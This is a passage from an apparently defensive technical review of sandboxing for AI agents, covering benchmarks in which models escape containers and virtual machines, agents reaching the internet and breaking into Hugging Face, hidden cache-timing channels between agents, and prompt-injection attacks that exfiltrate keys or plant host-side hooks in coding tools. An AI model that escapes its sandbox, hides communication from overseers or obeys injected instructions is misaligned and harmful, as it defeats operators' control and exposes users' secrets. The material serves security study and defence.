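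Monitoring software inside the virtual machine would make the agent's actions visible again only while the guest kernel is uncompromised. An agent that took over that kernel could switch the software off or alter its records. Abdollahi and colleagues report that audits after recent incidents found agents doing both. Their Airlock design runs the agent and its supervisor in separate virtual machines, and uses features of Arm processors to isolate them from each other and from the host. All the agent's file and network requests go through the supervisor, which checks and records them.

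On a development board, the prototype lost less than 15% of file-system performance but half or more of its network bandwidth. It also records only the requests that leave the agent's machine, so a security team would see which files the agent opened but not everything it did with them. Putting an agent in a virtual machine will probably hide some of its activity, so a company that must monitor every endpoint may have to choose a weaker sandbox or build its own logging.

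### Tests with planted weaknesses

SandboxEscapeBench, from Marchand and colleagues at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, measures whether a model can escape a badly secured container. Each of its 18 tasks contains a known weakness that the researchers planted. Four tasks involve Kubernetes or similar orchestration, eight involve the runtime or the container's privileges, and six involve the host's kernel or the way it separates processes. A security expert rated each task's difficulty from 1 to 5, where 1 means an obvious misconfiguration that a professional could exploit within ten minutes. Two other experts broadly agreed with the ratings.

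Each container runs inside a virtual machine, so a model that escapes the container is still confined. The model gets a shell, usually with administrator rights inside the container, and instructions to escape that don't identify the weakness. It succeeds if it retrieves a secret string from a file in the surrounding virtual machine. Each model attempted each task five times, for 90 runs per model, and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments models process) per run.

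GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 did well on the easy tasks. At difficulty 3, which requires knowing a specific weakness or carrying out an attack in several steps, both had a success rate of 40% (95% confidence interval: 26% to 56%). Neither succeeded at difficulty 4 or 5. Many runs cost about a dollar, so an attacker could afford to try often.

The paper contains two overall figures for Opus 4.5. The model's success rate across all runs is 0.49, or 44 of 90. Of those successes, 14 came at difficulty 3 and none above it, so the model must have succeeded in all 30 runs of the six easiest tasks. The paper also reports 56% for Opus 4.5 in a comparison with a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview. This is probably the share of tasks it solved at least once, because 10 of 18 is 56%.

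Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, less than five months after releasing Opus 4.5. It solved all 18 tasks at least once. The fair comparison is therefore 56% with 100% of tasks, or 49% with 84% of individual runs. Mythos Preview failed in 14 of its 90 runs, and the sandbox crashed in all 14, usually because the model broke it while trying to escape. Crashes also accounted for about half to two-thirds of the failures of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5. In a real deployment, a crash would stop the agent and might alert someone.

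Part of the improvement comes from a larger token budget. The newer models could use 100 million tokens per run, forty times as many as the older ones, and success in the original tests rose steadily with the number of tokens. The results don't show how much of the improvement came from the larger budget and how much from gains in skill. This may not matter much to someone running an agent, because an agent left to work for days also has a large budget.

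Opus 4.5's success rate on hard tasks roughly doubled when the researchers told it which weakness to look for. Tests that make the model find the weakness alone may therefore understate the risk from an attacker who knows something about the target. GPT-5.2 scored only 0.27, well below the older GPT-5, but it gave up early in 92% of its failures and often asked for proof of authorisation. Its low score reflects reluctance as well as ability, and a skilled attacker would use prompt injection to try to overcome that reluctance.

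The benchmark gives every task at least one way out by design, so it does not measure how often models escape from patched, well-configured containers. It also excludes hypervisor escapes, and nobody monitored the containers for intruders. During development, models found four escape routes that the researchers had not intended, two of which used default login credentials in the surrounding virtual machine.

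The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises against relying on a standard container as a strong boundary. As Marchand and colleagues summarise its guidance, organisations should treat hypervisor isolation as the minimum and put a container inside the virtual machine to remove network access and privileges the code does not need. The benchmark supports requiring hypervisor isolation for any container whose configuration nobody has checked carefully.

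### Escapes from virtual machines

Results from August 2026 showed that an ordinary virtual machine may not be enough either. *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), from the security company Trail of Bits, describes a test by one of the company's engineers, who had preview access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model specialised in security work. He told the model to break out of the QEMU and KVM virtual machine he would normally use as a sandbox.

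He counts three escapes, although the first attempt only crashed the host. After he updated the host's kernel, the model got out through flaws in a library that handles the virtual machine's networking. Developers had already fixed those flaws, but his version of Debian, a Linux distribution, had not received the fixes. He then rebuilt QEMU and the library from their latest source code. The model escaped again, over about twelve hours, by combining three previously unknown flaws with one that Linux developers had fixed without recognising it as a security problem.

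This was one person's test of one machine. He started the agent on the host because he expected crashes, so it could in principle have used that access to cheat, although he could inspect its final attack for this. He also ran an older Debian release whose kernel lacked one of the relevant fixes. A fully current kernel would have blocked that chain of flaws, but the model might have found another, and many organisations run systems no more up to date than his.

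The same model failed to escape from Firecracker, although it crashed the machine through kernel flaws that newer versions had fixed. Trail of Bits concludes that anyone containing such an agent should use a system designed to expose little code, install updates quickly, limit how long the agent can run and give it a fresh environment each time. One failed attempt is weak evidence that Firecracker would withstand a longer effort, but it suggests that the amount of exposed code matters.

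OpenAI has since tested its own boundaries in a similar way. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October 2026, describes how the company used its strongest models to attack the systems in which it trains and evaluates new ones. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* reports that the agents worked on isolated copies of the infrastructure, with access to its code and configuration, and found ways out of virtual machines. An ordinary attacker would rarely have that much inside information, but a company testing its own defences has good reason to assume that one might. Outside evaluators have not verified every fix.

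The agents also communicated between separate microVMs on the same physical machine. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel*, they did so partly by observing small timing differences in shared hardware, without any network connection or shared file. To leak data this way from a hijacked agent, an attacker would also need a program on the same machine to receive it. Most of the channels were slow, and in most tests OpenAI had told the agents where to look or how to encode messages. Organisations with very sensitive data can avoid the problem by not sharing hardware with strangers.

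These results complicate Anthropic's observation that standard isolation software held while the company's own additions failed. That observation comes from products in normal use, where few agents were trying to escape. GPT-5.6-Cyber had explicit instructions to escape and expertise that most models lack. In the formula for expected loss, the chance of escape *e* depends on the model as well as the boundary around it.

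### One layer for each kind of attack

Even a virtual machine that never fails doesn't stop every attack. Red Hat's *Why your AI agent needs two sandboxes* (2026) shows this with an assumed-breach test, which starts with the agent already hijacked and measures only whether the containment holds. Red Hat tested the same coding agent with OpenShell in a standard container, in a Kata microVM, and with OpenShell inside the microVM.

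In the first attack, which was set up much like the patch review, a commit message contained an injected instruction to send secrets to an outside server. The testers assumed the model would comply and ran the resulting command themselves. The second attack used a flaw that had been in the Linux kernel since 2017. The flaw lets a program without special rights alter the kernel's in-memory copy of a file that the program should only be able to read. Containers started from the same image can share those copies, so a change made in one container can affect another.

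| Configuration | Data theft | Kernel flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Kata microVM only | Data leaked | Contained |
| OpenShell only | Blocked | Changed a file seen by another container |
| OpenShell inside the microVM | Blocked | Contained |

OpenShell stopped the theft because its network proxy allowed connections only to the server that ran the model. Its Landlock and seccomp rules did not stop the second attack, because they rely on the kernel that the attack exploited. Red Hat adds that a similar flaw could in theory let an attacker alter OpenShell itself, since its enforcement code runs on the same kernel. That would violate Anderson's requirement that nobody can tamper with the monitor.

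Red Hat sells the microVM layer as part of OpenShift sandboxed containers. It published one outcome for each combination and did not report how many times it ran each test. Repeated trials would probably not have changed the table much, because a proxy that permits one destination should refuse all others every time, and Red Hat says the kernel attack always works on unpatched systems. The choice of attacks matters more. For each layer, the testers picked an attack that the layer was built to stop, and two such attacks cannot show how often the combination would stop an attacker who could choose any method.

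The microVM test didn't show whether the hypervisor would hold against an attacker who controlled the guest kernel, as it is designed to. The attack failed because of the way the microVM shares files with the host, so it never took control of anything inside. In the microVM-only configuration, secrets leaked over an ordinary network connection because Red Hat had set no rules about where data could go, not because of a flaw in virtual machines.

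## Limiting where data and credentials can go

A virtual machine without network rules does not prevent data theft, as Red Hat's microVM-only test showed. The hypervisor gives the guest a virtual network card, and the host forwards the guest's traffic without limiting which servers it can contact. For example, the developer might move her patch-reviewing agent into a virtual machine that holds only the repository token and the project folder, which includes some unpublished security fixes. If the agent were hijacked, it could still send both to any server on the internet.

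NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists control of outgoing traffic, or egress, as one of three mandatory defences against indirect prompt injection, but only recommends a separate kernel. Thoughtworks' *So, you want to run OpenClaw?*, a guide to a popular open-source agent, calls egress limits the most underrated control for agent safety. Willison (2026) reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger found an attack on Claude Code's auto mode that Rehberger says works 80% of the time. Rehberger recommends running unattended agents in a sandbox with restricted egress and no access to credentials.

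### What each checkpoint can read

A default-deny network refuses every connection that no rule permits. In a common design, the sandbox can connect only to a proxy, a program that forwards permitted requests and refuses the rest. In Puck, a software library that includes such a proxy, packet rules let the virtual machine connect only to the proxy's address, according to the library's documentation. The proxy runs outside the machine and checks each destination against an allowlist. The packet rules are essential because a hijacked agent can run a program that ignores the proxy if the sandbox only sets a variable directing programs to it, as some sandboxes do.

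If the hijacked agent tries to upload a file to an outside website, software can intervene at several points.

1. The program looks up the website's name. It sends the name to a resolver, which returns the numerical address of a server.
2. The program opens a connection to that address. A packet filter can compare the address and port number with its rules.
3. The program and the server set up encryption. The program's opening message normally contains the server's name in readable form, so a proxy can check the name without decrypting anything.
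4. The program sends the request itself, with a path (the part of a web address after the host name), a key or token that identifies an account, and the file. Encryption hides all of this from anyone between the program and the server.

To read an agent's encrypted request, a proxy has to receive the agent's connection in place of the server and open a second connection to the server. This works only if the software in the sandbox accepts the proxy's certificate in place of the website's.

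| Checkpoint | Can read | Cannot read |
|---|---|---|
| Name resolver | Host name | Anything the program sends after the lookup |
| Packet filter | Address and port | Host name, path, account, content |
| Proxy that leaves traffic encrypted | Host name, amount of data | Path, account, content |
| Proxy that decrypts traffic | Host name, path, key, content | Who owns an unfamiliar key, what the server does next |

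Each checkpoint has gaps. When a program looks up a name for which the resolver has no stored answer, the resolver forwards the question to a server that the domain's owner controls. An attacker who owns a domain can therefore receive data that a program hides in the names it looks up. Docker Sandboxes, which runs coding agents in microVMs, applied its allowlist to web traffic but let its resolver forward any name, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws. MITRE's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026), the official record, credits Sophie Lemos with finding the flaw and lists every version from 0.13.0 until 0.33.0 as vulnerable.

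OSV's *CVE-2026-12539* (2026) describes a related flaw involving ICMP, the protocol behind the ping command. Docker's software blocked ICMP when it created a sandbox's network but failed to restore the block when it rebuilt the network after a restart. Both flaws are rated medium severity, at 5.7 out of 10. By August 2026, the product sent web traffic through a proxy, required an explicit address and port for other connections, and blocked ICMP, according to @IT's *人が「承認」した無害なコマンドでAIが乗っ取られる*, a Japanese report on Docker's guidance.

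Agents do use such routes. In September 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training after an agent used name lookups to reach a chatbot on the internet (Green, 2026, *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*). Restricting the resolver to names on the allowlist, or having the proxy do all the lookups, can close this gap.

Packet filters work poorly for sites at large hosting companies, which put many websites behind one address. Docker (2026) added a warning to its product's help text that blocking a host name has limits when a permitted and a forbidden host share an address. Checking the host name in a connection's opening message avoids this problem for now, but a newer standard, Encrypted Client Hello, hides that name. An observer can then see that a user has connected to Cloudflare, for example, but not which website behind it the user wanted (Hackaday's *This Week In Security*,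 2026). OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, added support for the standard in April 2026. An allowlist that accepts the visible outer name in effect accepts every site behind it, so an operator who wants a strict list has to refuse these connections or decrypt them.

A decrypting proxy can apply much finer rules than a simple filter, such as permitting downloads from a site but not uploads. But it also handles every password and file that passes through, so a flaw in the proxy exposes more than a flaw in a simple filter would. Although it can read all of this traffic, it still needs a rule that identifies harmful requests.

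### A permitted address and the wrong account

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, lacked such a rule when an outside researcher showed the company that the agent could leak files. Cowork's egress allowlist included the address of Anthropic's API, because the product must contact the model to work. A malicious file in the user's workspace contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key, a string that identifies a customer's account to a service. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the workspace, and used the key to upload them to Anthropic's file storage.

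The proxy forwarded the request because Anthropic's address was on the allowlist. The key was valid, so Anthropic's server stored the files in the attacker's account. The virtual machine worked throughout, and the agent never contacted a forbidden address.

Anthropic now describes an allowlist entry as a "capability grant", because the entry lets whoever controls the agent use every function at that address. It had previously thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. Cowork needed access to Anthropic's address to call the model, but this access also allowed uploads to any Anthropic customer's account.

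To fix this, Anthropic added a proxy that decrypts traffic to its interface and forwards a request only if it carries the token issued to that virtual machine for that session, so the proxy rejects a key that an attacker has planted in a file. It also blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch something from an outside address on the agent's behalf.

The check has to happen on the user's side because Anthropic's servers accept any valid key, and a request from Cowork looks the same to them as one from any other customer. Inside the virtual machine, only one token is legitimate, so any other key is suspect. Anthropic put the proxy inside the virtual machine, where an attacker who took over the guest kernel could probably disable it. A proxy on the user's computer but outside the virtual machine could in principle make the same check more safely.

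OpenAI had a similar problem with a list of allowed domains in ChatGPT, which can display small web applications in an isolated frame. According to Willison, the security firm Parameter Labs combined several weaknesses to break out of the frame and reach users' private data. OpenAI's rules allowed scripts from only a handful of domains. One was YouTube, presumably included for its videos, but a function on YouTube's site could return any script an attacker chose. OpenAI fixed the flaw and paid a $5,000 reward.

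Checking the account stops an attacker who brings their own key, but data can also leak through the user's own account. The developer's agent is allowed to post review comments on a public project as part of its job. If an attacker tricks it into pasting an unpublished security fix into a comment, the comment passes both checks, because the destination is on the allowlist and the token is hers. To stop the leak, the system would have to check the comment's content or keep the fix away from an agent that reads strangers' patches.

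Attackers have already used victims' own accounts to publish stolen data. In August 2025, someone released malicious versions of Nx, a popular build tool, in a campaign known as s1ngularity. @IT's *手元のAIエージェントを乗っ取る「AI遠隔操作」の手口* reports that the software looked for AI agents on developers' machines and build servers, and started them with approval prompts off to search for files likely to contain secrets. It then published the results in a public repository under the victim's GitHub account. The security company GitGuardian counted 2,349 leaked secrets from 1,079 repositories. The attack began with ordinary malware rather than prompt injection, but an agent hijacked by prompt injection could upload data the same way. An allowlist that included GitHub would not have stopped the upload, nor would a rule requiring the user's own token, but a token without permission to create repositories would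 have blocked it.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, distinguishes whether an agent can reach a resource from what it may do there and for whom. In CoSAI's example, an agent could call a gym's booking service and act on anyone's reservation. The group recommends tying each action to a particular user, resource and set of conditions, and narrowing permissions each time one agent passes work to another. This takes far more effort than listing allowed host names, and the service the agent calls has to support it.

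### Keys the agent can use but not read

Network rules matter less if the sandbox contains nothing worth stealing. Patch review doesn't require the developer's cloud key, so she can leave it out. The agent does need a repository token and a key for the model provider, but neither has to be inside the sandbox.

Deno Sandbox, a hosted service introduced in February 2026, uses a credential proxy. The developer gives the service the real key and names the hosts that may receive it. Programs inside the sandbox have access only to a placeholder string. When a program sends a request containing the placeholder, a proxy outside the sandbox checks the destination. If the host is on the key's list, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key and forwards the request. If a hijacked agent sends the placeholder to an attacker, the attacker can't use it. If the credentials file stolen in Anthropic's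 phishing exercise had contained only placeholders, the theft would have been harmless.

The design has spread quickly. Willison found it in a tool from the hosting company Fly, and in November 2026 he helped release three sandbox servers that include it as an option. NVIDIA's red team also recommends it.

A credential proxy stops an attacker from stealing a key but not from using it through the agent. Docker Sandboxes keeps a developer's SSH keys, which log her in to remote servers, on the host. But it gives the sandbox a connection to the program that signs with them, because work such as pushing code requires it. According to @IT, Docker warns that code inside the sandbox can therefore use the keys while it is running. Network rules can limit which servers the code reaches, but not what it does on them.

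Operators can reduce that harm by giving the agent short-lived tokens with few permissions, like Cowork's session tokens, which Anthropic can revoke without affecting the user's own login.

An experiment with planted keys suggests that narrow permissions matter more than early expiry. Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026) describes how Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University published 300 software packages containing decoy keys for Amazon's cloud, OpenAI and Anthropic, without advertising them. The fastest use came after 7.86 seconds. In the first round of 100 packages, bots had used more than half of the Amazon keys within a minute, 93% within five minutes and all of them within fifteen, so a one-hour expiry would not have stopped them.

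The OpenAI and Anthropic keys followed a different pattern. Bots tested the OpenAI keys soon after publication and then left them alone for weeks, until someone emptied one account with 143 requests in under a day. The researchers suspect that thieves had resold the keys. If so, a short life would have helped, because the keys would have expired before the buyer got them. Limited permissions helped more consistently. In the second round, nobody ran a model with any of the OpenAI or Anthropic keys that had restricted permissions.

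The study concerned keys in public packages, not keys that agents leaked. The bots used keys to get free computing and skipped those that couldn't provide it. An attacker targeting a particular company may find even a token with narrow permissions worth using, so restrictions probably work less well against such attacks than the result suggests.

Temporary credentials can also be dangerous when they carry broad permissions, as two flaws in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore showed. The service runs code for agents in Firecracker microVMs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* reports that researchers at the security company BeyondTrust exploited weak checks on the names of packages to install, which let them run commands inside a sandbox and read its temporary credentials. Amazon fixed the flaw, BeyondTrust found a way around the fix, and Amazon fixed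 it again.

BeyondTrust says the Firecracker isolation held. The potential damage depended on the role the customer had attached to the sandbox, since the credentials gave access to everything the role permitted, possibly including other Amazon services. A sandbox without a role had no credentials to steal, so BeyondTrust advises customers to attach a role only when the code needs one.

Build pipelines combine these risks. These services, such as GitHub Actions, test and publish software automatically, and they often hold the tokens they need to do so. Companies now run agents in pipelines to review changes that outsiders submit, without a developer present. Cybernews' *Claude Code's preview pane could leak your secrets* mentions an experiment in which instructions hidden in such submissions led agents from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft to reveal API keys and access tokens. The article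 shows that the attack is possible but gives no success rates. A credential proxy would at least keep the real keys out of the agent's context. The safest arrangement is to review outsiders' submissions in a job with no publishing rights.

### When the credential proxy sends the key to the wrong place

A credential proxy holds the real keys, so its checks have to work. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories*, a series of articles on attacks against coding agents, promotes Docker Sandboxes as keeping credentials entirely out of the agent's reach. In November 2026, Docker fixed CVE-2026-136998, a flaw that could let the proxy leak the keys.

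The flaw involved kits, which are shareable packages of settings. According to Docker's documentation, a kit specifies how the sandbox should launch an agent and which network destinations and credentials it needs. The first time a developer used a kit, Docker's software asked for her approval and recorded which domains could receive her key. On later runs, it checked only that she had approved the service, such as Anthropic or GitHub, and not that the destination was still one of the recorded domains. This detail comes from IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务*, a Chinese news report.

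A kit's author, or someone who had taken over the author's account, could therefore publish an update that named a different destination. The proxy would insert the real key and send it there without asking the developer again. The log would show an ordinary permitted connection, with no sign that it had carried a key.

Peyton Kennedy of the security company Endor Labs discovered the flaw and demonstrated it with a test key for Anthropic's service. PCQuest lists 13 service integrations that shared the faulty code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub and Google. The flaw was present from version 0.43.0 until Docker fixed it in version 0.55.0, released on 30 November. The new version enforces the approved destinations and treats a credential with no approved destination as missing. The published findings do not confirm widespread exploitation. Users of the vulnerable versions should still replace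 keys that a kit might have exposed, because the logs cannot rule out a theft.

An attacker needed control of a kit the developer had already approved, which is harder than submitting a poisoned patch. But the attacker didn't need to escape the microVM or hijack the model, because the proxy could leak the key even if the agent behaved correctly.

NVIDIA's red team advises keeping secrets out of the sandbox and injecting them when needed, which Docker did. It also says users should approve every instance of an action that would otherwise break the isolation rules, such as a new network connection, rather than letting one approval cover later runs. Docker's software reused an old approval after the facts behind it had changed. Asking every time would bring back the approval fatigue that sandboxes are supposed to relieve, so a better rule is to ask again only when the destination changes.

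Docker tightened related rules that same month. A version released on 3 November stopped inserting custom secrets that had no list of destinations, and one released on 16 November fixed a problem in Docker's cloud service that let a kit's allowlist replace the customer's network policy in some circumstances. In all three cases, the boundary held only if the software compared the current destination with what the user had approved.

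### Traffic that the filter never examines

Even a correct allowlist does not stop data that leaves by another route. In October 2026, the security startup AIR reported such a route out of Vercel Sandbox, a widely used service for running code in isolation. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) explains that the attack exploits the way servers check digital certificates. The agent contacts a server on the allowlist, and a specially made certificate causes that server to contact the attacker's server and pass on the data. The sandbox's filter does not block the transfer because the sandbox itself never connects to a forbidden address.

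AIR says Vercel told it that a fix would take time because it was unclear how to make one. Vercel did not immediately respond to Smalley's request for comment. AIR found no evidence that anyone had used the method but could not rule it out. The attack sends data out through a permitted server, as in the Cowork case, except that here the server's owner had not intended to offer the function that the attack uses. No code gained access outside the sandbox, although the attack is called an escape in the headline.

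Claude Code's network sandbox had a simpler flaw. Its documentation said that an empty list of allowed domains meant no network access, but the program turned on network restrictions only when the list had at least one entry. A user who chose the strictest setting therefore got no network restrictions. Anthropic fixed this within three days by making an empty list turn on the restrictions too. Following Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults would have kept the network closed.

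Cybernews reports that a researcher has accused Anthropic of fixing two vulnerabilities in this network sandbox without properly informing users. The article includes no reply from Anthropic. If the accusation is right, nothing prompted the sandbox's users to check whether secrets had leaked before the fixes.

The application around a sandbox can also leak data. Noma Labs, a security research group, found that the preview pane in Claude Code's desktop version could run a script hidden in a web page from a stranger's repository. The script could read files containing keys and send them out without a new permission prompt. The pane had three layers of protection, but the program handled large files differently and did not apply the expected block on scripts to them. Anthropic's first patch closed only one way of reading the files, and the researchers found another. Anthropic rated the flaw's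 severity 8.7 out of 10 and has since released a complete fix.

To find out whether an allowlist works, an operator should test the list itself, name lookups, traffic other than web requests, how the sandbox behaves with an empty list and after a restart, and every part of the product that displays or fetches content outside the sandbox.

### Poor construction or a limit of sandboxing

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed an incident, not involving prompt injection, in which agents under evaluation reached the internet through a package service their sandbox was allowed to contact and then broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

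The incident adds to Anthropic's lesson about allowlists. In the Cowork attack, the hijacked agent used a function that Anthropic offered to all its customers. OpenAI's agents instead exploited flaws in the permitted service to take it over, which let them make any connection the service could make. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) concludes that if an agent can take over a destination on its allowlist, it can reach everything that destination can reach.

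The developer's agent similarly depends on a package registry, from which it downloads libraries. If her company runs its own copy of the registry, GitLab's advice applies directly. The company should block the administrative functions that downloads don't need and let the service contact only the registries it copies from. It should also watch for unusual traffic, such as long connections or large uploads, and protect the service as if it were exposed to the open internet. Limiting the service's connections would probably have mattered most in OpenAI's case, because the agents got out through a service that could reach everything.

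People draw different conclusions about sandboxing in general from the incident. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, by the chief executive of Coder, blames a poorly built sandbox. Coder sells environments for running coding agents, so he has a commercial interest in arguing that a better product would have worked. He uses a published scale that scores each layer of a sandbox from 0 (no enforcement) to 4 (the protected resource does not exist inside the sandbox). He gives OpenAI's network boundary a 2 and its handling of credentials a 0 or 1.

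The scores rest on thin evidence, as he partly concedes. OpenAI had published too little for him to score most of the layers. His low mark for credentials relies on the agents' use of stolen credentials inside Hugging Face, which is better evidence about Hugging Face's systems than about OpenAI's sandbox. The scale also rates designs, and a design's score reveals little about mistakes in the code. For example, the scale names a microVM and a credential proxy as designs that earn a 4. Docker Sandboxes has both, but its proxy could still send a key to an attacker.

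Other specialists blame OpenAI's precautions too. In ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?*, Joshua Saxe, a former technical lead for AI security at Meta, says the industry could have predicted the incident but had not taken basic measures to prevent it. In a comment that Willison quotes, the security researcher Thomas Ptacek says he believes an openly available model from 2025, with suitable software around it, could have escaped and attacked most networks in the same way. He thinks the episode surprised people only because they assumed OpenAI had sounder sandboxes. Green's account lends this some support, reporting that OpenAI staff saw an agent posting to an improvised message board in late May and did nothing, then rebuilt the package service in July without fixing a known flaw in its kernel.

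Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, says that containing an agent with an ordinary virtual machine won't work. His evidence is the Trail of Bits test, which covered escapes through the hypervisor, not the network. James Mickens, a computer scientist at Harvard, wants researchers to build stronger sandboxes, and his group has published a design for new software and hardware to make escapes harder. In the Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), he points out that outsiders cannot fully verify what the companies say happened.

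Poor sandbox construction explains much of the OpenAI incident, but configuring a sandbox properly is hard. The flaws in the package service were unknown when the agents found them, so installing every available update would not have been enough. OpenAI would have had to assume that the service could be compromised and limit its connections in advance.

Better-built sandboxes may not stop agents from passing malicious instructions to one another, according to Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University. OpenAI's agents worked in separate sandboxes, but they found that they could leave instructions for one another in a shared package cache, and the instructions changed what the recipients did. Green compares the cache to email, Slack and shared documents, which connect personal agents run by different people. An injected message could hijack one agent and make it send the same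 message to others, spreading by itself as a worm. OpenAI has published evidence that models will pass on such messages, although Green says nobody has seen one spread in the wild. Egress rules can slow such a worm but cannot fully stop it, because agents that handle email need to send and receive it.

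## Software and people outside the sandbox that trust its output

An agent can affect the computer outside its sandbox without sending anything over the network. The developer's patch-reviewing agent can write to the project folder, and she opens the same folder in a code editor that runs on the host under her account. Editors automatically look for a Python interpreter, scan the version history and start tasks defined in the project's settings. If a hijacked agent writes one of the files that control this work, the editor may run the attacker's command with the developer's full rights. This is not a sandbox failure in the usual sense, because the agent wrote only where it had permission.

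Researchers at the security company Pillar found this weakness in several popular coding tools. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes seven ways around the sandboxes of Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. The researchers argue that an agent can cause damage through anything it writes that the host later trusts. Pillar sells software that watches for this, so it has a commercial reason to stress the risk, but public vulnerability records and the vendors' own fixes support several of the findings.

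### How a settings file becomes a command

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, also accepts settings files in the format of Anthropic's Claude Code. These files can define hooks, which are commands that a program runs automatically at a set moment, such as the end of the agent's turn. *The hook was already in the workspace* (Cohen, 2026) shows how an agent could use hooks to get a command run outside the sandbox. In the patch review, the attack would go as follows.

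1. An outsider puts an instruction in a commit message or another text that the agent will read.
2. The hijacked agent, working inside the sandbox, writes a settings file with a hook into the project folder. The sandbox permits this.
3. The agent finishes its turn. Cursor's hook engine, which runs outside the sandbox under the developer's account, reads the file.
4. The engine runs the command. The command can read the developer's cloud key and contact any server, because the sandbox's file rules and network proxy don't apply to it.

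Cursor did not ask the developer to approve the command. *CVE-2026-48124 Detail*, in the US National Vulnerability Database, lists all versions before 3.0.0 as affected and states that the settings file could come from the agent or from a malicious project. An attacker who can get the file into the project therefore doesn't need to hijack the agent. *CVE-2026-48124* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates the severity 8.5 out of 10 and warns that the attack could persist across turns.

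Cohen suggests that such flaws arise because designers concentrate on their own product's settings and assume that supporting another product's format is harmless. He proposes a separate approval prompt that names both the command and the file it came from. His stronger proposal is to run hooks under the same sandbox as the agent's other commands, which would help even if the developer approved a hook without reading it. Such approval is likely, given that Claude Code's users approved about 93% of prompts.

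### Four kinds of failure

Cohen and colleagues sort their findings into four classes. The largest is project files that look like data but work as code, as in the hook attack. Cursor's Python extension ran an interpreter that the agent had modified. Its Git extension acted on version-control data that the agent had stored in a folder with an unusual name that the sandbox's rules did not cover.

Google's Antigravity editor had a similar gap. It blocked its agent from writing to a list of sensitive files, but the list omitted the file that defines automatic tasks. Lisichkin explains in *A time bomb in .vscode* (2026) that a task written by the agent would run on the host, outside Secure Mode, when the user next reopened the project. The injected text could get the agent to end its reply by asking the user to restart the editor, a request few users would find suspicious.

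Another class comes from sandboxes that permit everything their rules do not forbid. Antigravity's sandbox on macOS worked this way. In *Escaping Antigravity's Allow-Default Seatbelt*, Lisichkin (2026) got a system service to start a program outside it. Allowing actions by default is the opposite of Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults, and a hijacked agent can keep trying combinations of system functions until it finds one the designer forgot to forbid.

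Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI followed the safer rule of refusing whatever they did not expressly permit. *One Docker socket to rule them all* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes an attack that got around all three through Docker Desktop, a container program that many developers have installed. Its background service has broad access to the user's files. The sandboxes restricted the agent's own process but let it send commands to this service, which could read and write the user's home folder for the agent. The attack worked only if the user had turned on network access for the agent.

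The last class involves commands that a product treats as safe because of their names. Codex allowed certain Git commands to run outside the sandbox without approval, on the assumption that they only display information. Fogel (2026) found in *GitPwned* that one of them could also write files, including Git's settings. A hijacked agent could use it to plant a command that would run the next time the developer compared two versions of her code. Both the write and the planted command would run with her full permissions.

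| Product | What acted outside the sandbox | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Hook engine | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | Python extension | Fixed |
| Cursor | Git extension | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Codex | A Git command exempt from the sandbox | Fixed in version 0.95.0 |
| Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI | Docker's background service | Cursor fixed it; OpenAI and Google did not treat it as a flaw needing a CVE or a fix |
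| Antigravity | Editor's task runner | Google lowered the severity |
| Antigravity | macOS service that starts programs | Google lowered the severity |

Lisichkin's detailed account shows that the vendors disagreed about the Docker finding, which Cohen and colleagues' summary lists simply as fixed. Cursor rated it high severity and changed its product. OpenAI agreed that the behaviour was unintended and paid for the report, but classed it as informational because it depended on the user's configuration. OpenAI added that its current permission system blocks such local connections unless the user explicitly allows them. The Gemini CLI team replied that its documentation already described the risk.

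Google accepted both Antigravity reports as valid but lowered their severity because it considered the attacks difficult. The attacks would require social engineering or a user who trusts a repository containing an injection. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that Google patched neither flaw. It also reports Pillar's response that developers trust unfamiliar repositories every day.

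Google's argument is stronger for the macOS flaw than for the task-file attack. The macOS attack worked only if Secure Mode, which is on by default, was off and the user had let the agent run commands without asking. The task-file attack worked in Secure Mode and needed only a hijacked agent and a user who later reopened the project. Calling the task-file attack difficult comes close to relying on the model to refuse injected instructions.

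The contractor that screened Fogel's report for OpenAI could not reproduce the attack at first because the model refused the injected instruction. Fogel replied that a refusal on one attempt doesn't show what the software will do when the model complies. OpenAI later confirmed the flaw, with a severity of 8.6, and released a fix four weeks after his report. In several other demonstrations, Pillar gave the agent its instructions directly, so the results show that the boundary fails once an agent is hijacked but don't measure how often injected text would hijack one.

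### What it means to trust a folder

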